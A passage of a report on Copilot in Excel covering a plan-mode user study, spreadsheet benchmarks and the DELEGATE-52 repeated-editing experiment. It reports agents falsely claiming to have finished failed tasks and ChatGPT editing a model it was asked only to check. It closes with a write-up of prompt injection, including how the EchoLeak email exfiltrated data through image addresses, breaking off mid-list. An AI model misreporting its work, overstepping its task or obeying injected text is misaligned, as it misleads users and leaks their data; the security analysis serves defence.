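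These ratings concern the spreadsheet rather than the experience of making it, so they don't contradict the comparison. Most likely, participants liked working with a plan but did not like the resulting workbook any better. This weakens the researchers' suggestion that planning helped people build spreadsheets closer to their goals. They based it on participants making fewer refinements afterwards, but people may just have stated the same wishes earlier.

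### Feeling in control and finding mistakes

Few participants used the controls that set the prototype apart. The researchers surveyed five other tools with plan modes, and none let users edit a plan's steps directly or run only part of a plan. Only two of the 24 participants edited the plan in its pane, and six ran part of it. Ten revised the first plan, including those who requested changes in the chat. Still, 14 spoke well of being able to edit or rearrange the steps.

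The researchers conclude that such controls are valuable even when nobody uses them, because they give people a sense of control. That is plausible, and a control can be worth having for the rare times something goes wrong. But a sense of control helps people catch mistakes only if they act on it, and the researchers did not test this by making something go wrong.

The researchers also raise the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system's suggestions. Participants felt less steered by the agent when they planned with it, but they answered most of its questions and usually accepted its first plan. If the agent asks about rent, food and savings but never about annual insurance, the user may forget the insurance too. The researchers therefore want future versions to ask questions that make users think harder about their assumptions.

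The study does not measure whether planning helps people detect errors. Tasks such as choosing a film or making a personal budget have no single right answer. The researchers counted the features of each workbook and asked participants how they felt about it. They report no check of whether the formulas were right, so a participant could be very satisfied with a budget that added up the wrong cells.

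A plan would not necessarily expose such a mistake either, because it omits technical details. In the earlier sales example, the step "Add a total below the monthly sales" is correct even if Copilot then writes a formula that leaves out April. Clarifying questions are better at catching misunderstandings that Copilot's automatic tests would miss, such as whether the total should be before or after returns, but the user still has to look at the formula.

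Researchers could test whether planning improves checking by planting errors in plans and finished workbooks and counting how many people notice them. Planning might help, because users would know what to expect in the workbook. It might also make checking worse, if people who have approved a sensible plan feel they have already done the checking.

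## Spreadsheet tests of Copilot and its rivals

Spreadsheet benchmarks test whether finished workbooks are correct, which the plan mode experiment did not do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can compare several agents on the same work. Microsoft's latest published benchmark score for Copilot in Excel seems to be from September 2025, when the editing features were still in preview.

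The harder benchmarks of 2026 tested agents other than Copilot, including two close rivals that run as add-ins inside Excel, Anthropic's Claude for Excel and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Excel. Copilot can also run Claude and GPT models, but the add-ins' scores can't be treated as Copilot's because each product puts its own harness around the model, and the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

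### Microsoft's score of 57.2%

Edit mode, then called Agent Mode, solved 57.2% of the tasks in *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark has 912 questions from four Excel forums and blogs. The questions are often long because users explained what they had already tried and what had gone wrong.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues give a sample task on the project's website in which the user wants to extract part of the text string in each cell of a column. The table is missing some headers, and the results have to go in cells B3 to B14. A script then compares those cells in the finished workbook with an answer key, so correct results placed in C3 to C14 instead would score nothing.

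Most tasks come with three versions of the workbook. The first has the user's own data. Annotators changed the data in the other two to add awkward cases, such as an empty cell that should contain a zero. These versions catch solutions that work only for the original data. Ma and colleagues score the results under two rules. An agent that gets two of the three versions right earns two-thirds of a point under the lenient rule and nothing under the strict one.

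The human score often compared with these results, 71.33%, comes from the same paper. Four Excel experts attempted 50 of the tasks within one day and had to write formulas or code instead of typing in the answers. They scored 71.33% under the lenient rule and 62% under the strict one. tmobrien does not say which rule produced Microsoft's 57.2%, so Agent Mode was about 14 points behind the experts if it was the lenient rule and about 5 if it was the strict one. Because the experts attempted only 50 tasks in one day, their score is a rough guide to what experts can do, not an upper limit.

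Microsoft presented its result as being at the leading edge of current systems. The following month, Shortcut (2025), the maker of the rival agent that had changed customers' minds about waiting, published this ranking:

| Product | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 59.25% | Verified |
| Copilot in Excel (Agent Mode) | 57.2% | Unverified |
| ChatGPT agent, working with Excel files | 45.5% | Unverified |
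| Claude Opus 4.1, working with files | 42.9% | Unverified |
| ChatGPT agent | 35.3% | Unverified |

"Verified" means that the benchmark's own team ran the test. The other scores come from outside parties, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Shortcut led Copilot by about 19 tasks out of 912, which is too few to establish that Shortcut was the better agent.

Copilot's lead over ChatGPT and Claude is much larger, but Microsoft did not test all the products in the same way. It ran Agent Mode in its own testing environment, entered the tasks into Claude and Shortcut by hand, and copied the ChatGPT scores from OpenAI. Claude finished only 895 of the 912 tasks, and Microsoft excluded the other 17 from the calculation. Counting them as failures would lower Claude's score only slightly, from 42.9% to 42.1%. The absence of Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel from the ranking is a bigger limitation,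 because those are the products an Excel user would now compare with Copilot.

### Newer scores on the same benchmark

Scores on SpreadsheetBench have risen quickly. When Ma and colleagues tested the Copilot of 2024 by hand on about 5% of the tasks, it scored 20%, the best result in their paper. By December 2025 the record was 68.9%, according to Shortcut (2025). *WPS AI Excel Agent tops the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, surpassing Microsoft and OpenAI* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that an agent from the office suite WPS reached 73.46% in June 2026. The article adds that WPS was the first to surpass human experts, but this is true only of the experts' lenient score, because several agents had already passed their stricter score of 62%.

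Many of the highest scores now come from a smaller set called SpreadsheetBench Verified. Shortcut and the benchmark's original team released it in December 2025, after people checked 400 tasks to make sure a script could grade them reliably. A "verified" score on the full benchmark is something different, despite the similar name.

On this set, the spreadsheet company GRID scored 91.25% with a Claude Sonnet model in its own harness, as Sigurðarson (2026) reported in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*. An add-in called GPT for Excel, which is not OpenAI's ChatGPT for Excel, scored 92.5%. Its maker, GPT for Work, counts 370 correct answers, 11 wrong ones and 19 debatable ones in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*. The company has an interest in calling its errors debatable, but if about 15 of the 19 are, flaws in the benchmark now account for about half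 of the agent's missed tasks. Even a few would make the comparison with GRID less certain, because GRID's agent was only 5 tasks behind.

These scores can't be fairly compared with Copilot's 57.2%, because they are for a smaller, cleaner set of tasks and the products are up to a year newer. Copilot has also changed. Gao and colleagues' experimental agent, which edits Excel in a similar way, scored 84.7% on 315 SpreadsheetBench tasks, so the current Copilot would probably also score well above 57.2%. Neither Microsoft's June 2026 announcement for finance professionals nor its FAQ gives a new score, but both refer to a fuller account of the company's testing, so a new score may exist.

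### Long business workbooks

In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), researchers from Renmin University of China and several companies replaced the forum questions with long business tasks. An average workbook has 11.8 sheets, and solving a task means changing 593.5 cells on average. The 321 tasks are of four kinds:

- In 100 tasks, the agent completes a financial model that spans many sheets.
- In another 100, it looks for errors and repairs them, without knowing where they are or what kind they are.
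- In 97, it fills in a simpler template.
- In 24, it makes charts.

Financial experts made the tasks by taking finished workbooks and removing parts or planting errors. Two other experts then solved each task independently to confirm that it had only one right answer. Except in the chart tasks, an agent passes only if every cell in the workbook matches the original, including cells it didn't need to change.

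The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 34.89% of the tasks and only 12% of those that involved finding errors. In the financial models, it correctly changed an average of 89.69% of the cells it had to change but completed just 34% of the tasks. The scoring rule is harsh, since one wrong cell among a thousand counts as a failure. A colleague could correct that cell in seconds, but would have to find it first. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since the test in March 2026, so these figures are probably out of date.

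In one test, Claude had to fill in the gaps in a spreadsheet model of a bank. It wrote formulas from general financial knowledge, such as equity divided by the number of shares. The formulas were right in principle but referred to the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the cells were correct. The researchers found that the most common causes of failure were inspecting the workbook too little and choosing the wrong cells to change. Copilot also reads workbooks selectively, so it could fail in the same way.

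The researchers did not test Copilot. They tested four other products by hand (Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel, Kimi Sheet and GLM in Excel) on 30 tasks: 10 financial models, 10 error searches and 10 charts. None did better than the models in the researchers' own fairly simple harness, which lets the model run commands, view the workbook and submit the result. Claude for Excel scored highest of the four products, at 15.4%. That isn't a whole number of tasks out of 30, so the researchers must have given partial credit or left some tasks out.

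With so few tasks, one lucky answer adds about 3 points to a score. Shortcut, a competitor of all four products, also helped create the benchmark, although its agent was not in this comparison. The result is a good reason to doubt that a commercial add-in must be better than a simple harness, but it is weak evidence about how the add-ins rank.

The researchers also ran one model, GLM-5, in four harnesses on 50 tasks. It scored 15.45% in their own, 14.20% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 8.66% in two other coding tools, Cline and Kilo Code. The share of individual cells it got right varied by only about 4 points. The gap in completed tasks is again small, at three or four tasks.

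### Financial models built from scratch

*MBABench*, from researchers at Columbia Business School and ESB Business School, requires an agent to build a whole workbook, whereas SpreadsheetBench 2 gives it one that already has most of its structure. In one MBABench task, a fund is deciding whether to buy a fictional company called Macrohard. The agent gets a description of the deal and has to produce linked financial statements and the expected return over ten years.

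The fund's managers will want to change the assumptions, so the spreadsheet should recalculate the return if, for example, they lower growth from 5% to 3%. *MBABench* therefore has an AI grader judge the formulas and formatting as well as the accuracy. The grader agreed with human experts in 92% of 408 judgments.

Experts who inspected the workbooks found that Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel tended to enter hard-coded values where formulas should have been. The numbers were usually right, so the agents had probably calculated them elsewhere and pasted them in. This is the same fault as typing 500 into the total cell in the earlier sales example. Claude's ordinary web version produced better spreadsheets than either add-in even though it did not run inside Excel, but it also sometimes hard-coded values.

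*MBABench* discusses no results for Copilot, so it neither confirms nor refutes Microsoft's statement that Copilot does its calculations on the sheet. The models alone do not explain the add-ins' habit, since agents using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own apps and coding tools than in the researchers' in-house harness.

Some of the same researchers then made a harder version, MBABench-2.0, described in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026). It has 101 new tasks, and the longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. Every agent receives a set of house rules, such as how to display negative numbers. To pass, a workbook must answer all the task's questions correctly and meet all but a few of up to 126 applicable quality criteria. One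 criterion is that changing a start date should shift the whole timeline.

The best of more than 20 agents, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. This score may be too high, because the AI judge missed 11.1% of the real faults when Poeltl and colleagues compared it with experts on 12 workbooks. But they report no human score, so it is unclear how many professionals would pass under the same rules.

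Judged only on its answers, the best agent was right on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above. In 44% of the wrong attempts the agent had misread the instructions, for example by paying a full monthly salary twice a month, and in 28% it lacked professional judgment. Among the strongest agents, these two causes accounted for 85% of the wrong attempts. Copilot's automatic tests are worst at catching misunderstandings like these.

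Poeltl and colleagues tested the models in four kinds of harness: the vendors' own apps, coding tools, the Anthropic and OpenAI add-ins for Excel, and an in-house harness. They did not test Copilot. Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate differed greatly between Claude Code and Claude for Excel, as did GPT-6 Astra's between Codex and ChatGPT. But answer accuracy was largely stable across the commercial harnesses. The add-ins' workbooks were harder to audit than those the same models made in the vendors' apps, and often lacked names for key inputs, sources for assumptions, and notes explaining the formulas.

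If this pattern holds for Copilot, a user who selects Claude from its menu will get roughly Claude's ability to work out the right number, but Microsoft's software will have much more effect on how easily a colleague can follow the workbook.

### Microsoft's test of rebuilding workbooks

In August 2026, Microsoft researchers, including Mukul Singh, who helped build the Excel agent, published their own benchmark in *Back to the Future* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2026). They tested models in an experimental harness and did not test the Copilot product. The SheetCopilot agent in their results is an unrelated research project.

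The researchers took finished workbooks, many of them from the collapsed energy company Enron, and removed formulas, charts, PivotTables and conditional formatting, which colours cells according to their values. An agent had to restore the missing parts. Each of the 150 tasks has three sets of instructions, from very detailed to very short. The main results use the shortest set, which is closest to how people write.

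The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 writing VBA, Excel's traditional macro language, rebuilt everything correctly in 33.7% of the tasks. The way the model controlled Excel made a large difference:

| Model | Python | Office.js | VBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 19.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 22.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 14.4% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.0% | 14.7% | 22.8% |

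Uniyal and colleagues think that VBA and Office.js have an advantage because they include ready-made commands for Excel's features. In VBA, for instance, a single command creates a PivotTable, while the Python method takes several steps that can each go wrong. For the two GPT models in the table, however, Office.js did no better than Python. This is relevant to Copilot because Microsoft tested Agent Mode with JavaScript, the language of Office.js, and VBA does not run in Excel for the web, where Copilot must also work. But Copilot's harness also gives the model a reference guide to Excel's commands, so these scores do not measure the product's performance.

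PivotTables were difficult in every case. Even with partial credit, no model scored more than 10% on them with VBA.

The scoring can also penalize reasonable choices. In one example, the researchers had removed a column of body mass index (BMI) figures and a chart. The short instruction was to make a scatter chart "using Age and BMI data", with no location given for the recalculated BMI figures. The original had them in column D, and a model that put them in column F could lose points for work that most users would accept. In one analysis of failed attempts, the result was in the wrong place in 26.2% of cases, missing or the wrong shape in 62.3%, and the right shape but with wrong values in 11.6%.

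More worryingly, when attempts failed almost completely, the Claude models still claimed to have finished the job in 80.7% of cases and the GPT models in 43.2%. Copilot offered newer models than these by then, and its own checks may reduce the problem. Even so, users should open the workbook before believing a message that the PivotTable is ready.

### A hands-on comparison that included Copilot

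Kenji Farré, who teaches finance and Excel skills online, did include Copilot when he compared four tools in spring 2026. In Career Principles' *Testing 4 of the Best AI Tools in Excel*, he describes giving Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and a specialist tool called Tracelight the same prompts and files for five tasks. These were the times, in minutes and seconds:

| Task | Copilot | ChatGPT | Claude | Tracelight |
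|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract Amazon's balance sheet from a PDF and add ratios | 1:18, after a retry | 0:47 | 2:45 | 1:37 |
| Find the differences between two files | 1:34 | 1:03 | 2:28 | 0:02 |
| Build a 12-month forecast with three scenarios | 8:00 | 0:43 | 4:50 | 2:36 |
| Find errors in a financial model | Stopped after 10:00 | 0:34 | 2:04 | 3:31 |
| Reorganise and analyse World Cup results | 12:33 | 2:08 | 9:23 | 6:34 |

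Copilot had a different problem in almost every task. Edit mode did not work for the balance sheet, so Farré switched to chat mode, which produced a separate file with no formulas for the calculations. Copilot's comparison of the two files was basically accurate but hard to understand. In the World Cup task, one table blocked the space another needed, which caused an Excel error, and the slicers Farré had requested were missing. In the error search, Copilot produced nothing in ten minutes.

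The forecast was its best result. It was slow to produce and plainly formatted, but the model worked, whereas ChatGPT's broke when Farré changed the scenario. Speed was generally a poor guide to quality. ChatGPT was the fastest in four of the five tasks, but in the World Cup task it supplied hard-coded tables instead of PivotTables. It also changed the financial model when Farré had asked it only to look for errors.

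Farré concludes that Copilot came last in four tasks and did not finish the fifth, but in his own rankings it is last in three tasks and third in the forecast, with no result in the error search. He ranks Tracelight, which sponsored the article, first overall. Farré says that the sponsorship did not change his testing or scores, but some of the tasks suited Tracelight. For example, it finished the second task in two seconds because it has a dedicated tool for comparing files.

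This is also one person's trial, and Farré doesn't report repeating any tasks or say which model Copilot used. Edit mode might have worked if someone had run the tasks again the next day. Farré may also have used Copilot before the general release of 22 April, since the video of the test was out by late April, when HubSite 365's *Copilot vs Others in Excel* covered it.

Copilot also did poorly in an earlier comparison. In 2025 the spreadsheet researcher Simon Thorne ranked it second to last among the AI systems he tried, according to ICAEW's *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets*. Even the best system got only about two-thirds of the tasks right. Thorne may well have tested the older Copilot that mainly answered questions, so his ranking is weak evidence about edit mode. Farré's trial is more relevant. It shows that Copilot could fail at ordinary tasks around the time of its release,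 but not how often it did.

### Why the scores differ so much

An Excel agent can score above 90% on one benchmark and below 20% on another, even if both tests are sound. Much of the difference comes from the tasks and from what counts as success:

| Test | What an agent must do to pass a task | Best result | Copilot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, 912 tasks | Get the answer cells right | 73.46% | 57.2% (September 2025) |
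| SpreadsheetBench Verified, 400 tasks | Get the answer cells right | 92.5% | None found |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Match every cell, or pass a checklist for charts | 34.89% | Not tested |
| MBABench-2.0 | Get all answers right and meet nearly all quality criteria | 16% | Not tested |
| Uniyal and colleagues' benchmark | Rebuild the missing parts exactly | 33.7% | Not tested |

Checking cells against expected values is cheap and objective, but it can pass bad work. In *MBABench*, a version of Claude added up the wrong four quarters of a company's earnings and happened to get the expected value. A script that compared only the answers would have passed it, but the AI grader flagged the wrong range. In MBABench-2.0, one task requires a model of a company's finances for every day over ten years. Only Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork answered all 130 questions correctly. Its workbook still failed, partly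 because the dates and the ten-year period were hard-coded, which made it hard to reuse.

Judging quality is difficult too, because somebody has to decide how much a missing label matters compared with a wrong total. Poeltl and colleagues also publish a score out of 100 that gives credit for each criterion met, but an agent that returned the starting workbook unchanged would generally get around 50, so a score of 88 is less impressive than it looks. Vals AI, which tests AI models, used both methods in a benchmark it has since archived. It compared cells when the agent filled in a template and used a list of criteria with partial credit when the agent started from nothing.

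Luck matters too, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In Uniyal and colleagues' main results for Python, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 20.0% to 18.7%. When the researchers ran the test three more times, GPT-5.4 averaged 14.8% and Opus 18.0%. They write that the order of the models stayed the same across runs, but these two models swapped places between the main results and the repeat average. Poeltl and colleagues recorded only one attempt per task. Their best agent passed about 16 tasks, and with so few passes, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 24%.

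Tests also differ in how much time they allow an agent. A test that ignores time favours products like Shortcut's, which could work on one request for 25 minutes, while a reviewer who times the products may favour faster ones.

The products change without a version number that users would recognise. "Copilot in Excel" meant different things in September 2025 and April 2026, and Microsoft has replaced its models several times since. If a reviewer leaves the model menu on Auto, even two tests on the same day may use different models. A useful test of Copilot would record the date, app, mode and selected model, and repeat each task several times.

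Running Claude Opus on the same tasks in both Copilot and Claude for Excel would directly measure how much Microsoft's harness helps or hurts. *MBABench* uses software that operates products through their web pages, because many products offer no other way to automate a test. The same method makes this comparison feasible, since Copilot works in Excel for the web.

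## The DELEGATE-52 experiment on repeated document editing

In April 2026, days before Microsoft made Copilot's editing features generally available, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville published DELEGATE-52, an experiment on repeated document editing. The spreadsheet benchmarks give an agent a fresh file for every task, but in an office the same report or workbook may go through dozens of edits, and a mistake from the first can still be there after the last. The researchers had 19 models edit documents 20 times in a row, with nobody checking the work in between. By the end, even the three strongest models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average.

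The experiment included Claude and GPT models but not Copilot. It measured what happens to a file when an AI system edits it repeatedly, which the spreadsheet benchmarks mostly don't measure.

### How a round trip reveals damage

One of the document types in the experiment is an accounting ledger. Suppose a small charity has this one (a made-up example):

| Date | Entry | Category | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
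| 3 March | Train tickets | Travel | $84 |
| 5 March | Printer paper | Office | $32 |
| 9 March | Hotel | Travel | $210 |
| 12 March | Toner | Office | $95 |

The first request is to split the ledger into one file per category. The model should produce a travel file with $84 and $210, and an office file with $32 and $95. The second request is to merge the files into a single ledger in date order. If the model does both correctly, the merged ledger matches the original. If it writes $120 for the hotel, a program can find the mistake by comparing the merged ledger with the original.

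The researchers call such a pair of requests a round trip. Each request is a separate session in which the model receives only the current files and the new instruction, so it can't restore the ledger from memory. The next round trip starts with the files the last one produced, including any errors.

The main result is the reconstruction score after *k* interactions, where an interaction is one request. Since a round trip takes two, the score exists only for even values of *k*:

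RS@*k* = sim(*s*₀, *s*ₖ⸝₂)

Here *s*₀ is the original document, *s*ₖ⸝₂ is the document after *k*/2 round trips, and sim measures similarity from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 after 20 interactions means that the document is still 90% similar to the original after ten round trips.

For each type of document, the researchers wrote a program that breaks the text into its parts, such as the entries in a ledger or the ingredients in a recipe, and compares their content to produce a score. An extra blank line should not lower the score. To check that the programs detected real losses, the researchers deleted parts of documents. Removing one of four equal parts, for example, had to lower the score to 75% or less.

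With a round trip, nobody has to write a reference answer, because the result can be compared with the original document. To grade the split directly, an expert would have to prepare the correct category files for every ledger and might have to accept several layouts. Avoiding this work made it practical to include 2,125 editing tasks in fields as different as crystallography and music notation.

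A model that ignores both requests returns the original and scores 100%. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 examine 12,409 editing steps and found that the models had attempted at least part of the request in 93.8% of them, and only part of it in 16.7%. Partial edits are usually easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

The requests also have to be reversible, so the benchmark can include "split this by category" but not "make this more persuasive", which has no single inverse. Much of what people ask Copilot to do in Word has no single inverse either.

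### Scores after 20 interactions

DELEGATE-52 covers 52 domains, including accounting, Python code, calendars, recipes and fiction. The researchers collected 310 work environments, about six per domain. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a few pages), several editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require. The models worked through the tasks in shuffled order, starting again when no tasks were left, until they had completed ten round trips.

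The table shows the three best models and, for comparison, GPT-4o, which Microsoft's Excel team probably used in its early attempts at an agent. A critical failure is a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with a critical failure | Share of total loss from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
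| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.7% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The researchers considered a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain where most of the models met it.

A threshold of 98% is strict, but it's reasonable for a ledger. If 2% of a company's payments are wrong and nobody knows which ones, someone has to check all of them. For a collection of recipes, 95% might be acceptable.

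In single round trips, GPT-5.2 did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on natural prose, which fits the success with Python. Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local changes to the text. These differences are fairly small and come from one model, but they suggest that a long report in Word may be at more risk than a regular table in Excel.

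The best models also made mistakes that were harder to notice. GPT-4o damaged documents mostly by leaving things out, which a user might spot because the file shrinks. Missing content accounted for only about a quarter of the damage from the two Claude models. The rest was content that was still there but wrong, like the $120 hotel.

### How the losses compound

If a model loses a constant share *r* of the document at every interaction, (1 − *r*)²⁰ of it is left after 20 interactions. Claude Opus 4.6 ended at 73.1%, which corresponds to a loss of about 1.6% per interaction. A user who checked one edit might well miss a loss that small.

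Claude actually lost more at the start than a constant rate would predict, and less later. At 1.6% per interaction, it would still have had about 97% after the first round trip, but it scored 94.2%, a loss almost twice as large. If it had gone on losing content at that initial pace, it would have ended at about 55%.

One likely reason is that the later round trips repeated earlier tasks. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% of the content when it did the same round trip ten times, but only 66.9% when the tasks varied. Each new kind of request seems to introduce new kinds of errors. The documents also differ in difficulty, so a model may ruin the hardest ones early and leave the easy ones intact.

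The losses slow down but don't stop. When the researchers extended the experiment to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 fell to 58.7%.

An average curve is also misleading about any one document. About half of Claude's runs had no critical failure in 20 interactions. The other half lost roughly 54 points each to such failures, if the researchers' averages are divided among only those runs. A user therefore typically sees several good edits followed by a very bad one, and finding nothing wrong in three edits is little evidence that the fourth will be good.

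The early losses matter most for ordinary Copilot users, few of whom will make 20 large changes to a file without looking at it. In 13.7% of Claude's runs, or about one in seven, a critical failure occurred in the first round trip, which is a single change and its reversal.

### Long documents and irrelevant files

To measure the effect of length, the researchers took one document from each of five domains, including accounting and spreadsheets, and made versions of different sizes. GPT-5.4 then carried out the same tasks on each version:

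| Document length | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| About 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| About 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The difference between the shortest and longest versions grew from 7 points to more than 31. Even 10,000 tokens is only about 15 pages of prose, so many business reports are much longer than anything in this test. The trend may not hold for a 90-page report, though, because a product such as Copilot doesn't necessarily give the model the whole document or have it write all of it out again.

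The unnecessary files also lowered GPT-5.4's final score from 77.8% to 71.5%, although after two interactions the difference was only 0.4 points. A short test of a system that retrieves files, as Copilot does through Work IQ, could therefore make irrelevant files look almost harmless.

The researchers removed files that a model could easily confuse with the right ones. Real folders can contain such files, so the old budget draft in the warehouse example would probably be more harmful than the files in the experiment.

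### Why tools made the results worse

In the main experiment, the models had no tools. They received the files as text and wrote out the new versions in full, so they could make a mistake in any line, including lines they only had to copy. An agent with tools should do better because it could, for example, split the ledger by writing a short program that sorts the entries by category without retyping the amounts.

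The researchers tested this with four OpenAI models and a simple harness. The models could read, write and delete files, run Python code, and report that they had finished. All four did worse with these tools:

| Model | Score without tools | Score with tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% | −3.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% | −2.7 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% | −8.4 points |
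| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% | −9.1 points |

The average difference is about six points, even though the tools should have given the agents an advantage. The agents could ignore irrelevant files and opened only about a fifth of them.

This was the most disputed finding. In a discussion titled *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate* on the technology forum Hacker News, the commenter simonw wrote that a harness for reading and writing whole files was "just round-tripping with an extra step". The commenter added that frequent users already know not to pass long texts through a model repeatedly.

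The objection is largely right. The harness had no tool for changing one passage and leaving the rest alone. A model could make such an edit with Python, but the instructions let it choose its method, and even GPT-5.4 wrote files out directly in about half of the tasks. The researchers acknowledged that their harness was basic and that a better one might give different results.

A better harness would not necessarily solve the problem. Code copies amounts exactly, but a program that puts the hotel in the wrong category will still copy its amount into the wrong file. The experiment shows that adding tools doesn't guarantee better editing, but not how well an agent would do with tools designed for the job.

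### What the result means for Copilot

The experiment attracted headlines such as *‘LLMs are unreliable delegates’* in ITPro, which told readers that they probably shouldn't trust AI with work documents. Microsoft's researchers responded with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for work with little human checking, not a measure of a model's overall ability or user satisfaction. They also write that products can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools.

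Copilot has some of these protections. In Excel, it edits through code instead of retyping the whole workbook, and one of its tests could catch the wrong hotel bill by comparing the ledger's total before and after the split. People can also correct a bad edit before the next one builds on it.

But Microsoft gives no figures for how much such measures help, and the notes do not mention Copilot in Word, Excel or PowerPoint. It's plausible that Copilot preserves a ledger much better than the models did in the experiment, but so far the argument for this rests on its design. The researchers have released the benchmark, so Microsoft or anyone else could test this by putting its ledgers into Excel workbooks and asking Copilot to split and merge them.

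The experiment's results could also be too optimistic for Word and PowerPoint. All the main tests used plain text, and the researchers looked for specialised formats instead of ordinary office documents. An edit can damage a Word report's heading styles, comments or tracked changes, or a slide's layout, without changing any words. In a small test on photographs, none of nine image models scored above 31% after 20 interactions. That test used a different kind of score, so the comparison with text is loose, but the result is a reason to keep the original when Copilot changes an image.

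Danjou, in *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation*, accepts the finding and proposes the automated checks that programmers already use to catch human mistakes. Linters scan code for likely errors, and continuous integration runs tests whenever somebody changes the code. This is good advice for ledgers and other structured files, but it is harder to follow in a report, where a program can check much less. Python's high scores in DELEGATE-52 don't show that such checks work, since the models in the main experiment could not run any and were simply better at preserving code than other kinds of document.

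Another remedy, which takes almost no effort, is to tell the model to change only what the task requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (September 2026) measured how much models changed code beyond what a repair required. When the researchers explicitly told the models to preserve the rest, unnecessary changes fell in all 50 settings, and the share of successful repairs rose in 40. Unnecessary changes are not always errors, and the tests covered only code. Still, a manager who wants a new figure in the warehouse report might as well tell Copilot to update the cost table and the summary and leave everything else as it is.

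### How far the scores still apply

The exact percentages are probably out of date. Copilot has offered several newer models since April, and Microsoft's follow-up gives no scores for them. The only trend available is within the original experiment, where the share of content lost by OpenAI's models fell from 85.3% with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 28.5% with GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

If that pace had continued, an OpenAI model from December 2026 would lose about 15%. This is a crude estimate from two data points, and the newest models may well do better. But a score of 85% would still be far below the 98% the researchers required, and they expected worse results with longer documents and more varied tasks.

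The pattern of errors will probably stay relevant longer than the scores. According to the researchers, stronger models had fewer critical failures, and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small errors. As models improve, users will therefore see more good edits before the first critical failure, and may have stopped checking by then.

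## Security flaws that exploit Copilot's access to files

The models in DELEGATE-52 damaged documents by accident, but an attacker can also deliberately make Copilot do damage by putting instructions into an email or file that Copilot will later read, a technique called prompt injection. Since 2025, security researchers have used it to get private data out of Copilot and to make it falsify a report. Microsoft has fixed most of the individual flaws, but nobody has found a reliable way to prevent prompt injection in general.

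### How text in a file becomes a command

A model receives the harness's standing instructions, the user's request, and the contents of any files or emails all as text. Ordinary software separates instructions from data more firmly. Excel, for example, treats a typed entry as a formula only if it starts with a sign such as "=". A harness can mark a file's text as reference material, but the mark is also just text, and the model may still follow instructions in the file. CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self-propagating worm-like attack* (2026) gives this mixing of trusted requests and untrusted content as the reason prompt injection is so hard to eliminate.

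Suppose the manager in the warehouse example asks Copilot to compare quotes from three builders. One quote contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to describe the other two builders as unreliable. The manager can't see the instruction, but the model can read it and may follow it.

Copilot can't ignore every instruction in a file, because users often want it to follow them. A colleague may leave a comment in a Word report asking for a shorter paragraph, and workbook rules are instructions stored in the workbook. The model has to judge which instructions the user would approve of, and a skilled attacker can write text that misleads it.

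The harm depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only summarise the quotes, the manager gets a bad summary. If it can edit files, it can also change figures in the budget. And if it can read the manager's emails and reach the internet, it can send the emails' contents to the attacker, for example by including them in a web address it requests from the attacker's server.

Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Copilot can have all three. Work IQ supplies private context, and many files and emails come from outside the company. Sabotage doesn't require a way to send data out, because a falsified report can do harm even if no data leaves the company.

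### EchoLeak

EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot's chat months before the preview of Agent Mode. Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the details came out on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that began with one email. The victim didn't have to open it or click on anything. When the victim later asked Copilot about an ordinary work topic, Copilot searched the mailbox, found the email and gave its text to the model alongside the victim's private material. The email led the model to put sensitive information into the address of an image. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent that information to the attacker.

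Microsoft had several defences against this, and the researchers got past all of them:

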